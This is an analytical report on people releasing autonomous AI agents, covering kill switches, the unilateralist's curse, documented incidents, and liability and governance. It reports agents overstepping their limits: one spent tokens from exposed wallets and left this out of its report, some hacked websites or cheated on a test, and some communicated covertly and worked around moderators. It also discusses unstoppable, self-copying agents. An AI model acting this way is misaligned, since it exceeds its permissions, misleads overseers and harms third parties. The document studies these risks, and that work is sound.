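Most of these operators gave their agents open-ended goals and let them act without approval, which saved the operators work and lost them nothing. Nobody has shown that they gave up the ability to shut their agents off. NAVIR's makers promised an agent that no one could stop, but they were still repairing it by hand. None of the eight is known to have reached the stage that Qu and colleagues call launch-and-detach, in which no single party can easily stop the agent.

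Keeping an off-switch is weak evidence of caution, because a program on a laptop or a rented server has one whether or not its owner wants it. Hu and colleagues list "no by default" under kill switches for agents in secure enclaves on decentralised networks, and one developer told them that it is very difficult to have one there unless somebody builds it in deliberately. The makers of TEE_HEE and Spore.fun both built in some form of kill switch. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* promises "secure guardrails" in the same paragraph that announces the agent's release into the "digital wilderness". A careless operator using the same hardware could leave out the switch and lose control of an agent without deciding to.

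Some operators also have a reason to leave out a kill switch, which Hu and colleagues point out defeats the purpose of an agent whose appeal is that no human controls it. Researchers have a similar reason to limit human control, because human repairs compromised Spore.fun as a test of evolution. Hu and Rong also ask whether anyone should do such research on the open internet.

A more recent project has the same tension. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that rent servers, pay for them in bitcoin and start more copies. The project studies whether such a network can survive and grow "without further human intervention" after a person starts the first program. The researchers ran the real program against a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale live release. This was a sensible way to find faults, and most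 hobbyists don't do anything like it. But this kind of rehearsal tests whether the network will keep going, not whether people could stop it if they later wanted to.

There is no evidence that any operator in the table stopped an agent because its behaviour alarmed them. Agents stopped when traders lost interest, balances ran down or an outsider complained.

### From a stunt to a dangerous AI

ChaosGPT led the Center for AI Safety to argue that, once someone builds an AI capable of severe harm, one person asking for that harm is enough to bring it about. The argument holds only if somebody is willing to ask, that person can get hold of a capable enough AI, the AI does what they ask, and nobody stops it in time. ChaosGPT is evidence only for the first condition, and only that somebody would ask an agent that could not cause severe harm.

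Numbers matter here because a rare kind of person becomes likely to turn up in a large enough group. Suppose 17,000 people run agents, which is the number of human owners that Moltbook's exposed database contained. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving an agent a destructive goal, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^17,000 ≈ 82%.

If the rate is one in a million, the chance is about 1.7%. If it is one in 25,000, the chance is about even. The answer depends almost entirely on the real rate, which nobody has measured, and no one knows whether it is above or below one in 25,000.

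The number of operators will also change. Even if only one operator in a million would go to extremes, a group of a million has a 63% chance of including at least one who would.

People don't decide independently either. Fall's HustleGPT led others to try the same thing within days, and someone apparently answered ChaosGPT with a rival. If people copy each other's destructive goals, cases can cluster without changing the average number. The sum would then overstate the chance of at least one case and understate how many would occur together.

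ChaosGPT's operator has already given destructive goals to a harmless agent, so there is no need to estimate the chance that someone would. A more useful estimate is how many people would give the same goals to an agent that could carry them out. If only a tenth of the people who would do it as a joke would still do it then, and only a tenth of those could get a capable enough model, the share falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The chance that at least one person does it falls from 82% to 1.7%. Much of the disagreement about stunts like ChaosGPT is therefore about the size of these two fractions.

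### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation concerns people who are willing to do something destructive. Well-meaning people can also do harm by misjudging an act, and the same growth in numbers makes that more likely.

The winner of an auction is the person who valued the item most highly, and is therefore likely to have overpaid. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the idea to acts that affect everybody and that any one person can carry out. If each person acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

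In their model, an act has a true value *V*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates this value with a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, the chance that at least one person acts is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1, and people who are neither biased nor selfish estimate it with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone acts wrongly only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time.

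The same formula gives the chance of a mistake for worse acts and larger groups.

| True value of the act | One person | Five people | 17,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | Almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | Almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | Almost 100% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 42% |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

An act with a value of −3 looks good to only one person in 740, but a group of 17,000 would still almost certainly contain someone who did it. The last column is an upper estimate because it assumes that every owner considered the act and judged it independently. In reality, most would never think of it, and many would have read the same articles and made the same errors.

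Bostrom and his co-authors give an example that resembles a hobbyist releasing an AI agent. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

ChaosGPT doesn't fit this model very well, although the Center for AI Safety called it an example of the curse. In the model, everyone is trying to do good and some are mistaken, but ChaosGPT's operator gave no sign of having weighed the public benefit. Someone who released a harmful agent as a warning would fit better. One reader came close to this position in a discussion beneath *Personality Self-Replicators*, writing that it would be good for humanity's chances if self-copying agents ran out of control for a while, since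 people would then see the danger. The reader also thought it important that defences be poor at first, but admitted being very uncertain. Another participant replied that a warning loses its value if people learn that someone could have prevented the harm and chose not to. The first reader was not proposing to release anything, but a person who agreed with the argument could act on it alone in a weekend and so decide the matter for everyone else.

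### Can well-meaning people avoid the curse?

People who know about the curse can allow for it. A sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate, because winning would mean that everybody else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, Jonas could ask whether releasing Pip would still seem wise if he learned that everyone else able to do it had decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if they estimate the act's value at 0.54 or more. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

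*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse is not an inherent flaw in collective action and need not affect people who allow for it. The argument is mathematically correct but less reassuring about released agents. A single operator who has never heard of the curse could still release one, and an operator who has heard of it would still need to guess how many others were in the same position.

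A simpler rule is to go ahead only if a majority of the people able to do it would vote in favour. Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge that the vote should perhaps include everyone the act affects, which for a released agent would include bystanders. NAVIR's makers lost two votes among holders of Akash's token, but those votes were about funding, so the results did not forbid anyone to run the agent.

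*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a case for people who act without permission, drawing on a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that history does not clearly support their advice. Dissidents and inventors often did things that most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little extra recklessness helped.

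This objection is a good reason not to treat every hobbyist as a menace. The Polish operator who told an agent to pay for its own server asked nobody's permission, and published a more honest account of such agents' earnings than most companies have. The operator could have closed the server if the experiment had gone badly. The historical argument is much less convincing for an agent designed so that nobody can stop it, because the benefit of letting people try things depends partly on being able to undo the failures.

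### Were they only joking?

The most natural explanation for why people give agents ridiculous goals is that the agents are weak. ChaosGPT's operator could see that the program did little more than search and tweet. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, the program displayed a warning about continuous mode and asked whether to proceed, and the operator typed "y". This was less reckless than it sounds, because the warning was about continuous mode rather than the five goals. Someone using the same mode to look for headphones would have accepted the same risk.

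Some later evidence supports the reply. Agents were far more capable in early 2026 than in 2023, and none of the three 2026 agents in the table had a destructive goal. Their operators wanted to make money or get code changes accepted. People may make fewer jokes of this kind once the joke might work, but these operators may simply have found that memecoins make more money than YouTube videos. Three agents are too few to tell which explanation is right.

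The bigger difficulty is that goals written as a joke can stay the same while the agent becomes more capable, and the operator gets no warning when it stops being harmless. An operator can usually change the model by editing one line of a settings file, which leaves the persona file unchanged. ChaosGPT's goals were a paragraph of English, and anybody who copied them from the forum in 2023 could give them to a model from 2026, perhaps just to see whether the result was funnier.

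A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to a long task. If an agent never recovers from a mistake, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing a 50-step task from about 8% to 95%. An operator who gives the same instruction and leaves the agent unattended can therefore get much further with a more reliable agent.

### Would they stop if it became serious?

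Some people who release agents correct or stop them when something goes wrong. Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, immediately told it to put the person back. An owner in the Bau Lab's study panicked and took down an agent that merely seemed to be stuck. But MJ Rathbun's operator knew that people were angry and let the agent run for six more days, and AI Village admitted that it should have changed its agents' prompt sooner.

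All of these harms were mild, and an operator who shrugs off a rude blog post would not necessarily shrug off a risk to people's lives. But the cases do suggest that operators often wait at first, and that what an operator sees as part of the experiment may already be serious for somebody else.

An operator also has to notice the problem, which is harder than it sounds. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case where the operator was OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running it there required a fee in test tokens, but the company had given the agent no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

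The agent first tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly available recovery phrases, which are sets of words that work as passwords to wallets. One wallet held enough tokens, and the agent used them to pay the fees. In its logs, the agent discussed whether it had permission and concluded that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

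The loss was trivial, and the agent's reasoning about it was not absurd. But nobody had given it a destructive goal, a combative persona or a reason to fear shutdown. It was just trying to get test tokens for an app. OpenAI took 91 days to discover what had happened, even though it keeps logs and employs people to read them, while Jonas keeps Pip's logs on a rented server and doesn't read them.

### Frontier agents on ordinary tasks

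The wallet case is relevant whether or not an operator is joking. If capable agents sometimes take unauthorised actions while doing ordinary work, an operator can cause harm without intending any. Vice made a related point about ChaosGPT in 2023. In the best-known thought experiment about AI and extinction, an AI uses up the world's resources making paperclips, although its maker never asked it to hurt anyone.

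Several other cases came to light in 2026, though the evidence for some is better than for others. Grigera Naón reports that, according to the nonprofit Transluce, OpenAI agents tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks. Fortune (2026) describes agents that used a German wiki without permission to communicate with one another. The names of about half their accounts referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site, and the researchers who investigated inferred that employees had shut the agents down. Fortune published a second article, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026), two days after the first.

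The most dramatic incident of the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, is weaker evidence about everyday use. As Fortune (2026) explains, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and had deliberately removed or reduced their safeguards. The models broke in to cheat on the test, because Hugging Face held the answers. These conditions are quite different from those of a hobbyist asking an agent to answer fan mail.

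The broadest collection is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. It contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR compiled the catalogue for a review in February and March 2026 and has added to it since. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's reports on its models), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its task and did something to hide it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

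No agent in METR's catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one of them. METR judged that setting up a hidden copy able to survive a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities observed in agents using the models of early 2026. The catalogue cannot show how often such incidents happen, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and relied mainly on companies' public reports for the rest. METR also could not rule out worse cases that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

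For hobbyists, the reassurance depends on someone actually monitoring the agents. OpenAI responded to the wallet case by watching all its models' activity and alerting security staff if one went online without permission. MJ Rathbun's operator used several providers to avoid that kind of oversight.

The risk from carelessness grows with the number of actions agents take, whereas the risk from malice grows with the number of people, since each person decides once. If 17,000 agents each wake every half-hour, they wake 816,000 times a day. If one wake-up in 100,000 led to a serious unauthorised act, there would be about eight a day. This rate is as much a guess as the earlier ones, and most of the eight might be no worse than borrowing test tokens. But an agent with an open-ended goal never finishes, so it keeps having chances to make this kind of mistake for as long as it runs.

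### Do hobbyists lack the strongest models?

Hobbyists can't use the models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one running the agent that found the wallet. Companies can also refuse service to anyone who uses their public models for something harmful. In March 2026, *Personality Self-Replicators* predicted that this would contain the problem for a while, because models that anyone could download were still poor at long tasks. An agent that needed to run for weeks would therefore depend on a handful of providers. The essay put the chance of self-copying agents causing serious harm that year below 20%, excluding scams that humans had started.

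This is the best of the three objections, but the obstacle it describes is temporary. The same essay predicts that downloadable models will become good enough to run such agents, and an operator would then no longer need a provider's consent. Safeguards in these models are also easier to remove. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of further training removed all of a downloadable model's safety limits. An operator with such a model would not meet the kind of refusal that ChaosGPT got from its helper.

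An operator doesn't need the best model to hurt somebody. In February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer using whatever model its operator could rent. The strongest model available to hobbyists may well still be too weak to cause mass harm, but it is already capable enough for harassment, fraud or spam.

Stronger models will also attract help. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that humans may assist a self-copying agent at any stage because it persuades them, it pays them or they believe in the cause. One reader of the essay partly attributed OpenClaw's popularity to people's fascination with "having a pet gremlin". An agent that is cleverer, funnier and better at making money than ChaosGPT will have more supporters, and some of them will be able to offer it a server.

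### How to tell play from willingness

A destructive sentence in a prompt is almost no evidence of what the operator would do if it came true. The operator's other choices are better evidence.

One sign that an experimenter is serious is spending money or effort on the agent's capabilities. ChaosGPT's operator used free software and seems to have added little beyond, perhaps, a way to tweet. Somebody who meant the five goals would have given the agent better tools. Posting a 25-minute video of a plot suggests that the person wants viewers, since anyone who wanted the plot to succeed would have every reason to keep quiet. The publicly known cases are therefore mostly play, and their harmlessness is poor evidence about any that remain hidden.

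How a person responds to a model's refusal is also a useful test of how serious they are. A joker can stop there, because the refusal already makes a funny screenshot. Looking for a model without safeguards and repeating the request shows much more serious intent. So does demonstrably destroying one's own means of stopping an agent and setting no timer to restore it. NAVIR's makers came closest to this in writing, but they also held two public votes on their funding, which would be unusual for people with sinister aims.

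The best evidence would come from watching the same people as their agents became more dangerous. Researchers could ask volunteers to write goals for an agent in a sealed test environment, telling half of them that it was a toy and the other half that it could do real damage if it escaped. If destructive goals appeared only in the first group, that would strongly support the optimists. An ethics board would want to examine closely what the researchers told the volunteers, and people who know they are in a study may behave better than they would at home.

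The study would also have to be very large. If none of *n* participants does something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one person in 10,000 would give a dangerous agent a destructive goal, researchers would need about 30,000 participants without a single case. Even if none of Moltbook's 17,000 owners had given an agent a destructive goal, the rate could be as high as one in 5,700.

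Only the providers have enough records to count how many customers give agents destructive goals, how many of those also supply money or hacking tools, and how many carry on after a refusal. If they published those three counts, better estimates could replace the guesses in the probability calculation. The counts would still leave out anyone who runs a downloaded model at home.

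## Who can stop a released agent, and who answers for the harm?

A provider sees only the calls customers make to its own models. Four other parties can interrupt a released agent: its operator, the company hosting its program, the payment services it uses and the platforms where it posts. The table shows what each could do about Jonas's agent, Pip.

| Who | What they can see | What they can cut off | What Pip could still do |
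|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Logs, memory and persona file | The whole program | Nothing, unless a copy is running elsewhere |
| Provider | The text of every call to its models | The model | Nothing, until it has another model |
| Hosting company | The customer's account, payments and network traffic | The server | Nothing, until someone restarts it elsewhere |
| Payment service | Payments, and sometimes the customer's identity | Some or all of the money | Post until the bills fall due |
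| Platform | Posts, log-ins and complaints | One account | Post on other sites |

### Who has stepped in so far

The operator has the most information about an agent and the most control over it, but may not be watching it. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave his OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Boyd could hardly miss this, because the messages were coming to his own phone. If the agent had written only to strangers, he might have found out from a complaint.

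A provider can close a customer's account, but none is known to have closed the account of MJ Rathbun's operator. According to commenters on Shambaugh's blog, bystanders filled the agent's GitHub pages with text that makes Claude refuse to continue, apparently to stop the agent. This could work only while the agent was using Claude, and it probably also stopped Claude from answering people who asked about the story, including Shambaugh.

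Hosting companies can close a server without knowing what the program on it does, though no released agent is known to have lost its server this way. They also control who can rent a server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3, cites tests in which models could set up cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves. The models still failed to complete the full process of copying themselves onto outside machines, and struggled particularly with identity checks. Those tests date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

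A bank can freeze an account and often reverse a payment. With most cryptocurrencies nobody can do either, so Pash could not recall the tokens Lobstar Wilde gave away. But Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known dollar stablecoins, can freeze those tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. Allen and colleagues point out that payments through x402, the standard Automaton uses, are overwhelmingly in stablecoins. An Automaton therefore depends on the company that issues its money as well as the companies that supply its models.

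Platforms can act most easily, because they can suspend an account without finding its owner. Twitter seems to have done this to ChaosGPT. GitHub left MJ Rathbun's account open after the article, and The Decoder reported that the agent was still active there while nobody had claimed it. Suspending the account would have stopped the agent from proposing code, but the program would have kept running.

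### Why these controls are getting weaker

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no provider monitors its calls. If the operator also runs it at home, no hosting company is involved either. Shambaugh, discussing his own case, says that the refusals AI companies build into their services do not help when a model runs on a personal computer.

An operator who uses several providers gives each of them only part of the record. This may hide less than MJ Rathbun's operator hoped, because an agent's program sends the session's transcript so far with every call. A provider that receives just one late call can therefore read what happened earlier in that session. But it can't see other sessions, and one strange transcript is easier to dismiss than several.

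Crypto payments don't go through a bank or its identity checks. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can still intervene, but they can't see the instructions behind the payments. An exchange could notice a large withdrawal but have no way to know that an AI agent had made it.

### The IC3 survey on unstoppable agents

Over two dozen researchers contributed to the IC3 survey, published in June 2026. Ari Juels, its co-editor, said in the University of Bern's announcement that combining crypto and AI carelessly "can be like soldering Jell-O".

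Part of the survey concerns "unstoppable autonomous agents", which the researchers define as autonomous agents that nobody can shut down. They say somebody could build one on purpose, or an ordinary agent could escape the environment meant to contain it and copy itself. They do not report that either has happened.

Allen and colleagues base their concern on trends. METR found that the length of the tasks leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have also already copied themselves within a single machine. Allen and colleagues worry, too, that an agent with a harmless goal would have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. They leave open how anyone could reliably find and stop an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

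The survey is more sceptical about crypto companies' claims that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues separate three properties that people tend to confuse:

- An agent has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules.
- It has *execution autonomy* if people cannot tamper with it or shut it down.
- *Automation* means only that it can do something, such as make a payment, without asking for approval each time.

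A crypto wallet lets an agent make payments automatically. Lobstar Wilde could send tokens without asking Pash, but the wallet didn't make it smarter or harder to switch off. Ordinary payment systems can also automate payments, so an agent doesn't need crypto for this.

The distinction is useful, but a wallet can indirectly add to an agent's execution autonomy, since an agent would have to pay for its next server to keep running without its operator. Few agents seem to be using their wallets by themselves, though. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes IC3 research on more than 1,900 projects, which found no clear evidence on most platforms that the agents were making their own trades. Token holders, who may have been paying for autonomy that did not exist, had lost a total of $191.7 million.

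### What crypto adds to the harm

Juels and Bill Marino had written about the dangers a year earlier. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its crypto holdings and starts a pyramid scheme. It runs the scheme through a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that collects and pays out money automatically. They use the example to explain three additional harms, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

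Autonomy here means that people may be unable to stop or undo what the agent does. Even if the operator shuts the agent down, its smart contract stays on the blockchain and can keep attracting victims. The term is confusing because it refers to the contract's permanence rather than the agent's independence.

Anonymity makes it hard to connect the scheme with an agent or its operator. Investigators might not even realise an AI was involved, so such cases would also be hard to count.

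Automaticity means strangers can work for the agent without trusting it, because the contract guarantees payment once the job is done. Someone might rent a computer to the agent without knowing the customer is an AI. In the worst case Marino and Juels describe, the agent offers a bounty for a crime, and the offer remains open after the agent is gone.

The paper argues that agents could do these things but doesn't document them doing so. It also overstates its case in places. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, but later discuss stablecoin companies that freeze them.

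### Would the technical remedies work?

Marino and Juels want developers to test agents for harmful behaviour before giving them wallets. They also propose spending limits, wallets that need a second signature for a payment, and kill switches for smart contracts that agents create. Exchanges could watch for trading patterns typical of agents. Stablecoin companies could hold unusual payments until a person approves them with a fingerprint or face scan, although an agent might trick the person into approving.

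Allen and colleagues add circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly starts spending faster than usual. They explain that a poor reputation is not enough of a deterrent, because an agent acquires one only after it has caused harm.

A spending limit is easy to evaluate. The most an agent can lose is the smaller of its balance and

daily limit × days until somebody notices.

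If Jonas limits Pip to $20 a day and checks on it every week, he can lose at most $140 between checks. If he doesn't look for 25 days, Pip can spend the whole $500. A daily limit gives an operator time to act, but the operator still has to check on the agent.

Most of these measures also depend on the operator choosing to install them, but exchanges and stablecoin companies can impose checks on someone who doesn't want them. Controls on money would not have stopped MJ Rathbun from harming Shambaugh, because it did so with a blog post.

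### Who is liable if nobody ordered the act?

An agent cannot be a defendant. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the law treats AI as property, which has no rights or duties, so a victim needs a person or company to sue.

Some defendants have blamed the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

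California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the legislative history in *California § 1714.46* (2025). It has no minimum size or revenue, so it applies to a hobbyist as well as to OpenAI.

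The rule removes an excuse but does not by itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff has to rely on other law, such as California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Legislature, 2025). A defendant can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

For an operator who did not order the harm, the best defence is probably that it was unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an email. The user can foresee that it will write some text and press send, but may not foresee a decision it makes hundreds of steps into a longer task. The paper adds that this defence will weaken as people learn what agents do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) argues that published incidents already put deployers on notice that agents may exceed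 their instructions and do something irreversible.

In February, MJ Rathbun's operator could say that no agent was known to have attacked a reviewer. Someone who gave an agent the same instructions in December could no longer say so, partly because MJ Rathbun's attack was known by then.

### Is an agent more like an employee or a contractor?

*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) compares agents with people who work for others. An employer is generally liable for harm that an employee causes on the job, but not if the employee abandons the job for their own purposes (a "frolic" in legal terms). Someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.

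Yao argues that an agent that chooses harmful means to an authorised end is like a contractor, and that one that adopts a new aim is like an employee on a "frolic", acting outside the job for their own purposes. In both cases, much of the liability would shift to the company that built or deployed the agent without making it ask for confirmation. For MJ Rathbun, Yao would consider how much freedom the operator deliberately gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. The developer might still be primarily liable if the software let an agent publish damaging claims without review.

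By this test, the operator has a weak defense. They told the agent not to ask them how to respond, then let it run for six days after learning that people were angry. The developer has a stronger defense than Yao suggests, because OpenClaw's standard persona file contained a warning about public actions that was missing from MJ Rathbun's.

The comparison with contractors is also flawed because a contractor has duties and usually some money, so a victim who cannot sue the client can sue the contractor instead. An agent has no duties, and unpaid volunteers may have written its software. If courts excused operators for giving vague instructions, they would reward people for being less attentive.

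*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a person who can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably controls it in the legal sense. Nearly every operator so far could do all three. If an operator deliberately destroyed the off-switch and then claimed to have no control, a court could treat destroying it as the careless act.

Sometimes the operator pays. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao reasonably argues that a request for meetings should not authorise a payment of that size, but the other party may have had no way to know what Heyneman had asked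 for.

### Would a defamation claim succeed?

A defamation claim suits the attack on Shambaugh better than a general negligence claim, because the main harm was to his reputation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, an American plaintiff has to show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault and damage.

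The best-known case about AI is *Walters v OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT gave a journalist a fabricated allegation about Mark Walters, a radio host. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports the court's reasons, and the table compares them with the evidence about MJ Rathbun's article.

| What a plaintiff has to show | *Walters v OpenAI* | MJ Rathbun's article |
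|---|---|---|
| A false statement of fact | A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact | The invented details may count; "little fiefdom" is probably opinion |
| Publication | A journalist received it | It was on a public blog |
| Fault | Walters did not prove carelessness or the stricter standard for public figures | The operator denies reading it beforehand, but it stayed online after complaints |
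| Damage | Walters did not prove any | Some readers believed the article, but a financial loss would be hard to prove |

Shambaugh would have an advantage over Walters, because the article was public and made its accusations without the warnings about errors that accompany a chatbot's answers. Proving fault would be harder. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, he would have to show that the operator knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who never read the article could not have known they were false, so the argument would be about whether refusing to look was reckless.

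Canadian courts might find the operator liable more easily. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, an article by the law firm Bennett Jones, says these courts could find that a person assisted an agent's defamation by giving the agent certain roles and objectives, or by leaving out safeguards. The persona file and the instruction to blog would be relevant to both.

These are predictions, and no court is known to have decided a case like Shambaugh's. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026) found that the early lawsuits against AI companies were struggling. Those companies had disclaimers and had not chosen the victim, so the results are weak evidence of how a court would treat an operator who left an attack on a named person online.

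### When the operator is anonymous

A victim in the United States can sue an unnamed person and ask a court to order a platform or provider to identify that person. This takes money and time and works only if the company has accurate records. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

Even a victim who identifies the operator may not be able to prove what happened. Yao wants courts to rely on the agent's log of instructions, outputs and actions, but the operator usually holds that log and could edit or delete it. As a partial solution, Ramakrishnan proposes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that if a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, a jury should be able to hear the negligence case without further proof of carelessness. This would help victims who have only the agent's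 output, but it would also bring some careful defendants to trial.

Another approach is to collect money for compensation before any harm occurs. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes first holding an agent's human sponsor liable, then gradually moving to compulsory insurance and to crypto that the agent deposits as security. A deposit could compensate a victim even if nobody identified the operator. The paper's objection to sponsor liability is that sponsors would keep tight control of their agents to avoid paying, though that control would benefit bystanders.

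Under crypto regulation, it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue if an agent ran a service by itself. Allen and colleagues explain that the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau regulates businesses that exchange or administer digital money, but not ordinary users. In the prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a service that conceals where crypto came from, the argument was more about who kept the service running than who wrote the code. NAVIR's makers, who were still repairing it by hand, would be easier to reach than someone who launched an agent and left.

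### Do frontier-AI laws apply to hobbyists?

Frontier-AI laws concentrate on the companies that train the strongest models and mostly do not cover people who release agents. California's SB 53, for example, requires such companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Someone who rents a model and writes a persona file has no duties under that law.

The EU's AI Act also sets rules for deployers, those who use an AI system, but the strictest apply to high-risk uses such as hiring. Its definition of a deployer leaves out people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would probably exclude someone like Jonas, at least until he started running Pip as a business.

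An individual operator is therefore more likely to face an ordinary lawsuit than an AI regulator. California's ban on the autonomy defence is the clearest 2026 rule that applies to both individuals and companies. It helps victims only after they have been harmed, and only if they can find the operator.

### Rules that volunteers wrote themselves

Open-source projects can act without waiting for a court. Matplotlib already required a human to be involved in new code when Shambaugh rejected MJ Rathbun's proposal. Its *Contributing guide* now makes contributors responsible for anything they produce with AI and forbids agents to interact with the project directly, including by proposing code, reporting problems or commenting. People may use AI to understand the code or translate their own writing. The maintainers may ban irresponsible users or report them to GitHub.

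The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another major Python project, likewise requires a human to check and submit any code an agent wrote. It is based largely on the policy of a third project, SciPy. A smaller project, silx, follows NumPy's rules, and its *Policy on generative AI* also bans AI from tasks marked as easy, because their value lies in what a person learns by doing them. Shambaugh gave the same reason for closing MJ Rathbun's proposal.

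These rules let a volunteer close a proposal without debating whether the code is good. They don't prevent an agent from posing as a person or publishing its complaints on its own blog. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging AI agents $100 in bitcoin for each proposal. Fifty proposals would then cost an agent's operator $5,000, but the fee would also exclude careful people who couldn't afford it. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from someone.

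### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Shambaugh has called for rules that make AI agents identifiable, their owners traceable and their operators liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. Some of the technology needed for this exists. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists several systems that let agents find and recognise one another, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol and ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum.

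Developers designed these systems mainly to help agents do business together. In Google's system, an agent presents a card describing its abilities and origin, but Allen and colleagues point out that the agent or its operator supplies this information. Recording the information on a blockchain preserves it but doesn't verify it. Ruan concludes that OpenClaw's wider community has plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance.

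The main objection to compulsory identification is that honest operators would pay for it while dishonest ones would ignore the requirement. If 10,000 people ran agents and registration cost $20, the 9,900 honest operators would pay $198,000 in total, and the 100 who meant harm wouldn't register. Platforms could block unregistered agents, but a dishonest operator would then present the agent as a human. To catch it, the platform would have to check its human users too, which would reduce their privacy.

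This is a strong objection if malicious people cause most of the harm. But many operators in the publicly known cases were careless, and careless people may well register. If 300 of the 9,900 were careless, the scheme would cost $660 for each careless operator it made reachable. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an early complaint would prevent.

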